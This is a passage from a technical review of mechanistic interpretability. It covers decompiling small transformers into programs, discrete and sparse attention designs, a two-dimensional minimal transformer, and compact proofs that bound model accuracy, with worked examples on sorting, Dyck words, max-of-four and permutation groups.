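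Interpreting the sorting program was only partly automatic, because the library contained nothing suitable for its learned attention table or its MLP. The researchers worked out what these do by inspecting the table and feeding sample inputs to the MLP. At each step, the model has to find the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. The table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLP picks the number with the largest share of attention. When no larger number exists, the attention spreads out and the MLP produces the end marker.

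One of the languages consists of the Dyck words whose level never exceeds 4. Its program uses uniform attention, which gives the shares of start markers, ones and zeros so far. Since there is only one start marker, its share serves as a unit:

level = (share of ones − share of zeros) / share of start markers

After 110, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the level is 1. The model allows another 1 if the level is below 4, a 0 if it is above 0, and the end of the word if it is 0. This rule is correct for Dyck words of any length, because the level determines what may come next. But the model has to detect smaller differences in the shares as words get longer, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 98.3% on words of more than 100 letters. Wen and colleagues had already proved that uniform attention can solve such tasks. However, the models for maximum levels of 2 and 12 gave ones and zeros different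 attention weights, which led to more complicated versions of the same algorithm.

The method failed for a maximum level of 3, although the model made no errors at any tested length. The same happened with four other languages, including the language of strings that never contain three zeros in a row. In all five cases, the model's answers depended on the nonlinear part of the rescaling. A failed decompilation therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a simple algorithm. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss one, though they consider this uncommon.

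They also trained ten models from different seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised to longer inputs and 56 gave a program. The two outcomes were strongly linked, but two models for one task gave a program without generalising, and three for another generalised without giving a program.

Models with different connections sometimes decompile to the same program. All ten models for the most frequent symbol gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections. But the seven decompiled models for copying without repetition gave three different programs, so decompiling doesn't always remove the differences between seeds.

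The method currently applies to decoder-only transformers similar to GPT-2. Someone would have to extend it to an encoder and cross-attention before using it on the zeta map model.

### Attention as a pointer

Researchers can avoid much of this pruning by training a transformer that is already close to a program. The models in *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) make discrete choices about what each part reads, so researchers can convert them directly into code, but their variables are mostly limited to a fixed set of categories. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary numbers with a design called the Discrete Transformer.

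In this design, the residual stream at each position is a list of separate numbers. Every head and MLP appends its result to the list instead of adding it to existing values, so earlier results stay readable. By the end of training, each head selects one position and copies one number from it, and each small MLP selects two numbers from the list and combines them into a new one. These selections start as soft mixtures and gradually become single choices as a temperature setting falls from 10 to 0.1 during training.

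Zhang and colleagues then convert the trained model into Python:

1. For each head, they test two hypotheses. Under "fixed offset", the head nearly always reads the position a certain number of places back, so most of the attention lies on one diagonal of the map. Under "windowed extremum", it reads the position with the largest or smallest value among the last few.
2. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data.
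3. They start at the output and work backwards, replacing each variable with its definition until only the input is left. They drop variables with very small output weights.

One task is to compute the XOR of the current bit x and the previous bit y. Two heads both fetched y, and symbolic regression gave the following for one MLP:

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

The output was −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y, with the contributions of the two heads combined. Multiplying this out gives about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. This matches x + y − 2xy, an exact formula for XOR, to within the rounding of the printed coefficients.

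Most of the benchmark comes from MIPS, a method that Michaud and colleagues published in 2024 for extracting programs from recurrent networks. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the Discrete Transformer's programs were always right on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. On the other four, the Discrete Transformer's programs were right 99% of the time for binary addition, 98% for balanced brackets, 67% for division by 3, and 2% for a physics task called "magnetic". On five tasks with decimal numbers, which MIPS cannot handle, their typical error was below 0.01.

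These results are limited in scope. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules cannot be written with their standard set of operations, and they normally used sequences of length 10. For tasks that depend on the whole sequence, the model also receives its earlier answers, so it can compute a running total by adding the newest number to the last total. Without those answers, a model whose heads each copy one number needs many layers to combine information from many positions. By contrast, a single ordinary head with uniform attention can count symbols over an entire input, as the Dyck word program does.

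Some heads matched neither hypothesis. In the bitwise "and" task, one such head had a disordered attention map. Tracing the program backwards showed that neither the output nor any later part used its result, so Zhang and colleagues could drop it. They report that all unmatched heads in the benchmark were either unused like this one or contributed negligible amounts. This is a better reason to ignore a head than a disordered map, because every connection in the model is explicit. But the two hypotheses weren't enough for every task. They had to add a third for looking up a value by its key, and allow soft attention again for averaging all numbers so far.

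### Removing connections after training

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further train an ordinary trained language model to use fewer attention connections. They multiply each attention weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1, with a probability of being open that depends on the query and the key. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as long as the model's prediction error stays below a chosen limit.

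The gates act after the softmax, so a head with nothing useful to collect can close them all instead of attending to a marker. Accordingly, attention to the start marker in GPT-2 fell to about zero from the sixth of its twelve layers onwards.

With the error limit set slightly above the original model's error, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and a 7-billion-parameter model kept 0.44%. The sparse models also needed fewer parts for a given task. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer when copying a sequence of letters, and 9 in the sparse version.

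They illustrate the benefit with two small transformers that add two-digit numbers, each with four layers and one head per layer. The ordinary one spreads its attention over many positions, while the sparse one's attention maps resemble addition on paper. For 47 + 38, the first layer would pair 7 with 8 and 4 with 3, and the second layer would attend to the carry from the units. When a sum needs no carry, the second layer doesn't make that connection.

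This example doesn't show what the ordinary model was doing. Draye and colleagues trained the sparse model separately, with a penalty on connections from the start, so the two models may use different algorithms. The maps also don't show how the MLPs add the digits or whether the position labelled "carry" stores a carry. Patching that position with its value from a sum without a carry would test the label directly.

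### Two dimensions

Another way to make a transformer readable is to keep all its vectors short enough to draw. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer in which every token vector, query, key and value has two entries. Its input is a sequence of plus signs and whole numbers from 0 to 10, and it sees at most eight tokens at once. After each plus sign, it has to produce the most recent even number, so 5 3 8 7 + is followed by 8. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop and reduced the error rate on this rule from about 90% to nearly zero.

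In a plot of the token vectors, the even numbers are spread out at the top, the odd numbers are bunched together in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both. The position vectors form a ladder, with the first position at the bottom and the last at the top. To see why this helps, let q be the query of a plus sign, xⱼ and pⱼ the token and position vectors at position j, and W_K the key matrix. Apart from scaling, the score is

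q · W_K(xⱼ + pⱼ) = q · W_K xⱼ + q · W_K pⱼ

The first term can favour even numbers and the second can favour later positions. Suppose that an even number scores 12, anything else scores 0, and each position adds 1.5 more than the one before:

| Token | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | + |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Position score | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 1.5 | 15 | 4.5 | 6 |
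| Attention weight | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The 6 gets nearly all the attention. This method works only if the score advantage of even numbers is larger than the whole range of position scores. Otherwise, a recent odd number could outscore an older even one. The even numbers must also have nearly equal token scores, but they can still differ in the other direction of the plane, which lets the head pass on which even number it found. The learned arrangement, with the even numbers spread out and the positions on a ladder, is consistent with this. In the plot of queries and keys, the keys of the even numbers are also closest to the queries of the plus signs.

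The model has one layer, so each query or key depends only on a token and its position. With 12 tokens and eight positions, there are 96 possible queries and 96 possible keys, and these determine the model's attention on every input. In a second layer, queries and keys would also depend on the rest of the sequence, so a plot could show only a sample of them.

### The price of a readable model

Restrictions can change what a transformer learns. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately with the task of finding the larger of the last two numbers. Normally, the Discrete Transformer computed y + max(0, x − y) with an MLP. When they removed the MLPs, a head learned to point at the larger number and copy it. In another task, about a spring, the model learned the rule

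yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When the researchers hid the last two answers from the model, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. This rule follows from the first by replacing yₜ₋₁ with yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁. Both rules are correct for the task, and the researchers determined which one the model learned by choosing which earlier answers it could see.

Training a model further to make it sparse also changes it. For two language tasks, Draye and colleagues found that only 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. When they matched each sparse head with the corresponding original one, the strongest connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They accept this as a consequence of the method, which is meant to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it.

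Limiting vectors to two dimensions can rule out an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 combines circles at five frequencies, which need ten dimensions. A two-dimensional model could hold only one circle, so even a clear plot of it could not show how the larger network adds.

Decompilation doesn't have this problem to the same extent, because it begins with an ordinary model and compares the program with that model. But it may produce no program, even for a model that works perfectly. For someone who only wants an algorithm to prove correct, a restricted model that can learn the task is as good a source as an ordinary one.

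None of the four papers reports new mathematics. They recover known procedures for sorting, copying, counting and simple arithmetic, so the results can be checked. The zeta map would be a harder test with a known answer. If someone extended decompilation to cross-attention, the resulting program might show whether the model reads only down-steps or follows the scaffolding map's queues.

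## Proving that the trained model follows the algorithm

The proof that the scaffolding map computes the zeta map does not use the trained model's weights. A theorem about the model would have to start from its 339,716 parameters. It might state that a network with these weights gives the correct output for at least 95% of all Dyck words with n = 13. Running the model on every word would prove this, but would not show how the model works. A proof that uses a stated mechanism to reach the bound with less computation would also be evidence for the mechanism.

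Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed proofs of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and they prove that this number is always a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. Running the program on the trained weights completes the proof, and the amount of computation measures the proof's length. If the researchers have misread the model, the bound is still true, but it will probably be too low to be useful.

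### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different seeds to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with one head, vectors of 32 entries and no MLP, and it answers at the last position. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs.

The head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Its attention scores (before the softmax) hardly depend on the number at the last position, and they rise by about 1.2 when the number attended to increases by 1. A 48 therefore gets about e^1.2, or 3.3, times as much attention as a 47. The order of the numbers hardly matters either. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

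### From attention scores to a bound

The model answers correctly only if it pays enough attention to the largest number. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, full attention to the largest number usually gives the right answer a final score at least 7 higher than that of any other answer. Full attention to a smaller number can put a wrong answer ahead, typically by up to about 43.

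Suppose the largest number occurs once and the other three are all smaller by g. If w is the attention weight on the largest number, the right answer leads by at least 7w − 43(1 − w), leaving aside the small effects of position and of the last number's own vector:

| Gap g | Ratio of attention, largest to each other | Weight w | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.525 | −16.7 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 0.786 | −3.7 |
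| 3 | 36.6 | 0.924 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 121.5 | 0.976 | 5.8 |

In 88% of inputs, every number other than the largest is at least 3 below it. With a gap this large, the model gives the right answer whatever the smaller numbers contribute, so they don't have to be checked individually. A proof that relied on this gap for every input would have to count the other 12% as errors, although the model gets nearly all of them right.

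A longer proof avoids this loss by examining the smaller numbers, but not in every combination. If position has no effect, the head's output for 50, 47, 30, 12 lies between its outputs for 50, 47, 47, 12 and 50, 30, 30, 12, because the output is a weighted average. If the right answer scores highest for both of those sequences, it also scores highest for the original one. Gross and colleagues prove a version that allows for position. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are on the order of 64³ of these, even for longer lists.

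### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. One runs every input, one checks the combinations of three numbers, and the other 100 are shorter and use more of the mechanism. These are averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Gap in attention scores | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
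| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they combine contributions that depend on the same number. Suppose one contribution is y and another is −y, for y from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums add up to −10 because they occur at different values of y. The better version avoids most of this gap by moving the average dependence on y from one contribution to the other before taking the minimums.

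A good interpretation of the model should lead to a proof that is both short and gives a tight bound. Both are needed because running the model on every input gives the tightest bound without any understanding, and a short program that always returns a bound of 0 is also valid. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to depending only on the number being read, which suggests that a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound.

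Proofs reduce computation more for longer lists. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the proof with three numbers established an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes. Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy at 99.5% from a sample of inputs.

### Small errors that add up

Parts of the weights that look like noise are a problem for the shortest proofs. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. After removing the main patterns from each matrix, Gross and colleagues were left with an error that changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. A step from one number to the next changes the score by about 7 on the same scale, before the division by √d, so the error is harmless.

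But they had to multiply out the four matrices to find the figure of 1.85, and a shorter proof is supposed to avoid that work. A bound that takes little compute uses only the overall size of each matrix, slightly more than 10, 4, 4 and 10. It allows an error of 2,732, equivalent to about 400 steps on a scale that has only 63. Another bound, based on how much each matrix can stretch a vector, gives 43, or about six steps. A more careful method lowers this to 5.67, less than one step.

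The crude bounds are so high because they are calculated as if the errors in each matrix lined up with those in the next in the worst possible way. The errors don't line up this way in the trained models, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. More layers would give the errors more chances to combine. Gross and colleagues also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the head copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries.

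### Comparing accounts of group multiplication

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare the representation and coset accounts of how networks multiply permutations. They trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention, and multiplies all 14,400 possible pairs correctly.

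Wu and colleagues found a structure not described in earlier accounts. The matrices of the simplest four-dimensional representation shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in the same way the permutations shuffle five objects. The network has neurons for every ordered pair of these vectors, including a vector paired with itself, so 25 neurons are enough.

With the five objects labelled, each neuron performs one test from the coset account by subtracting a label supplied by b from one supplied by a. One neuron per test is enough, although taking the absolute value of each difference would need two. Each label occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign across a candidate's five differences, so the differences add up to 0. If any difference is nonzero, at least one must therefore be positive, and its ReLU output lowers the candidate's score. For a = 43152, b = 25134 and the labels 1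 to 5, the wrong candidate 32451 has the differences 0, 0, 0, 1 and −1, so it loses 1 point, while the correct product 32415 loses none.

A neuron's input weights fit this description exactly when they come from a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both earlier accounts were therefore right about individual neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation more often than the other, because the less common one needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons.

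Wu and colleagues turn an account into a proof as follows:

1. Use the account to build an idealised network as close as possible to the trained one.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, find an upper limit on how much the trained network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The trained network must be right on all of them.

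In their own idealised network, the score of a candidate c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The correct answer therefore has the same lead over the next-best candidate for every pair (a, b), so step 2 requires only one run of the network.

| Basis of the proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of inputs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Account of Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

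The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the failing networks did not fit their account, because different neurons used different labels or some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%. The reported times do not include the search for the vectors and labels, which Wu and colleagues repeated several times per network, keeping the best result.

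The 0% result doesn't refute the coset account. A proof has to cover the worst case for anything an account doesn't specify, and the coset account doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds when its test fails. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also obtained no useful bound from the representation account, which doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices. A poor bound is therefore only weak evidence against an account, even though a good bound is strong evidence for it.

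Stander and colleagues supported the coset account by altering trained networks and measuring the effect, but these interventions do not by themselves show that a network uses cosets. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53, where exact cosets cannot be the explanation because 53 is prime, and the effects went in the same direction. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0% in both kinds of network, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss in both.

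The new account covers a smaller share of the networks trained on some other groups. It failed for 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects and for 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

### Modular addition and later work

Compact proofs also helped explain the pizza method of modular addition. Wu and colleagues report that Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) found that ReLU neurons can approximate an integral. Suppose each neuron of one frequency has a phase φ, receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and contributes to candidate c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). Summing the contributions over all phases gives a multiple of the pizza score. A real network has finitely many phases, so its sum differs from the integral. Yip, Agrawal and Gross used this description to bound the error in linear time.

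In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross discusses using such proofs as a benchmark for interpretability. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes them in a framework for judging explanations, where a tight bound is a sign of accuracy and a proof that takes little compute to check is a sign of simplicity. The coset result is a reason for caution, because a low grade may come from the translation into a proof rather than from the explanation.

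*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find a circuit that is guaranteed to agree with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs. The method can also guarantee agreement over a continuous range of patched values, whereas ordinary patching tests only values taken from selected inputs. The experiments were on vision models. Such a guarantee shows which parts of a model are sufficient to match the whole model in that region, but a person still has to work out what algorithm those parts carry out.

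### A proof for the zeta map model

For the zeta map model, the theorem would be that the decoder writes all 26 letters correctly for at least a certain share of the 742,900 words. The decoder gets a word right exactly when it chooses each letter correctly given the correct letters before it, so the proof can ignore incorrect beginnings and consider only about 19.3 million next-letter choices. But small losses could add up, since a proof that failed for a different 1% of the words at each of the 26 steps would cover only 74% of them.

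The proof would need to establish three things from the weights:

1. The encoder's vectors contain the information that the algorithm uses, such as the level at each down-step, with a known limit on the error.
2. At every output step, the attention scores of the positions that the algorithm reads exceed the others by a large enough gap.
3. The decoder's MLP turns the collected information and the previous letter into the right next letter, by a lead larger than all the accumulated errors.

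The scaffolding map is not yet detailed enough for the second step, because it reads up-steps that the model almost ignores. Errors could also build up through two MLPs, several attention steps and the rescaling between them, and Gross and colleagues already had difficulty with four matrices. Their trick of replacing one number with another would also be harder to use, because changing a single letter of a Dyck word always unbalances its ones and zeros.

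The vectors entering the encoder depend only on a letter and its position, so there are only about 50 different ones. A small table therefore contains every attention score the encoder can produce, which would help with a proof.

At n = 13, running the model on every word is a simpler way to prove its accuracy. At about two operations per parameter and position, this takes roughly 10¹³ operations, a tenth of what Gross and colleagues needed to run every input for one of their models. If the 100% accuracy that Huang and colleagues report covers all 742,900 words, they have already done this check, apart from possible rounding errors. A compact proof would then not make the model's accuracy any more certain, but it could test the scaffolding map against a sweep or the procedure that reads only down-steps.

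The exhaustive check takes a lot of computation for longer words, since there are about 6.6 billion of them at n = 20. A compact proof could reduce that work, but it would have to be about a different model, because this one appears to have no position vectors for words longer than 26 letters.
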